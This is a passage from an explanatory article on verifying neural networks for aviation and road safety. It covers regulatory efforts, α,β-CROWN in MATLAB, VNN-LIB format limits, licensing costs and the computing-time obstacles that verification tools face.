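Engineers still lack settled methods for producing this evidence. EASA's research project MLEAP, launched in 2022, set out to evaluate methods on three applications: speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and visual inspection for maintenance. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, several areas need more research before there are efficient and practicable means of compliance.

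The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual applications, working out what evidence each one needs, and intends broader standards to follow.

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian. Manufacturers have to look for dangerous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components. Since nobody can define a pedestrian precisely enough for a verifier to check, much of the safety evidence for a camera-driven car has to come from scenario tests like those on the track.

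### A verifier inside MATLAB

Since release R2026a, engineers have been able to run α,β-CROWN, one of the leading research verifiers, through an add-on to MathWorks' MATLAB software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to load a network, specify the input limits and expected advice, and call a single function to verify it.

The example sets 17 options by hand, following settings the verifier's developers published for these networks. The user has to rescale the network and the inputs to match the competition's version. For example, a distance of 60,000 feet becomes 0.667. If an engineer rescaled the network but not the inputs, the verifier could return a valid proof about the wrong situations. The example runs on an ordinary processor, but using a GPU requires another MathWorks licence.

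### Obstacles other than computing time

Tool developers and benchmark designers describe several difficulties that a faster computer would not remove. One is that verifiers do not support every operation engineers use, so people change the network before verifying it. Some databases, for instance, use a small network to choose which of several others should answer a query. Many verifiers cannot handle that choice, so the α,β-CROWN team trained one larger network to replace the whole group. For an object detector, the team replaced the main part with a much smaller network. A proof then applies only to the changed network.

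VNN-LIB, the standard file format for properties, led to similar workarounds. Its first version had no sines or cosines, so researchers studying power grids built those calculations into the network itself. It also could not compare two runs of a network, which a general monotonicity property requires. The Collins properties avoid this problem because they compare each prediction with one fixed point. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports both trigonometric functions and comparisons between runs, but tool support is still incomplete. Only five of the 13 competing tools settled any of the 50 questions about the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, which the organisers published only in the new format.

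Another obstacle is that the leading verifiers are complicated to configure. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly for this reason, and presents its results as a sign of what non-experts can expect. SuperSimple settled 46% of the questions on the regular track, about half as many as α,β-CROWN.

Licences add cost and paperwork. NeuralSAT and Bright need the commercial solver Gurobi, as α,β-CROWN does for some problems. CORA and NNV need MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, but its developers offer free licences for academic research. NNV's developers have written a successor, n2v, in Python to make it easier to adopt. It needs no commercial licence, but in 2026 it settled 16% fewer questions than NNV.

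Some systems were also never designed for verification. One team wanted to verify a program that combines neural networks with rules from physics to detect faults in the wheels that turn satellites. They could not verify the whole program, so they used Marabou to check the local robustness of its networks. In the taxiing study, Boeing could state a requirement for the whole aircraft, but nobody had a requirement for the network that a verifier could check on its input images.

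Computing time is a separate problem. It did not prevent verifiers from settling the Collins questions about bearings, but CORA's developers note that a single question about a harder network can take several days, which they consider hard to justify. Their benchmark therefore allows an average of 30 seconds per question, and the best tools settled 84% of its 180 questions within the limit.
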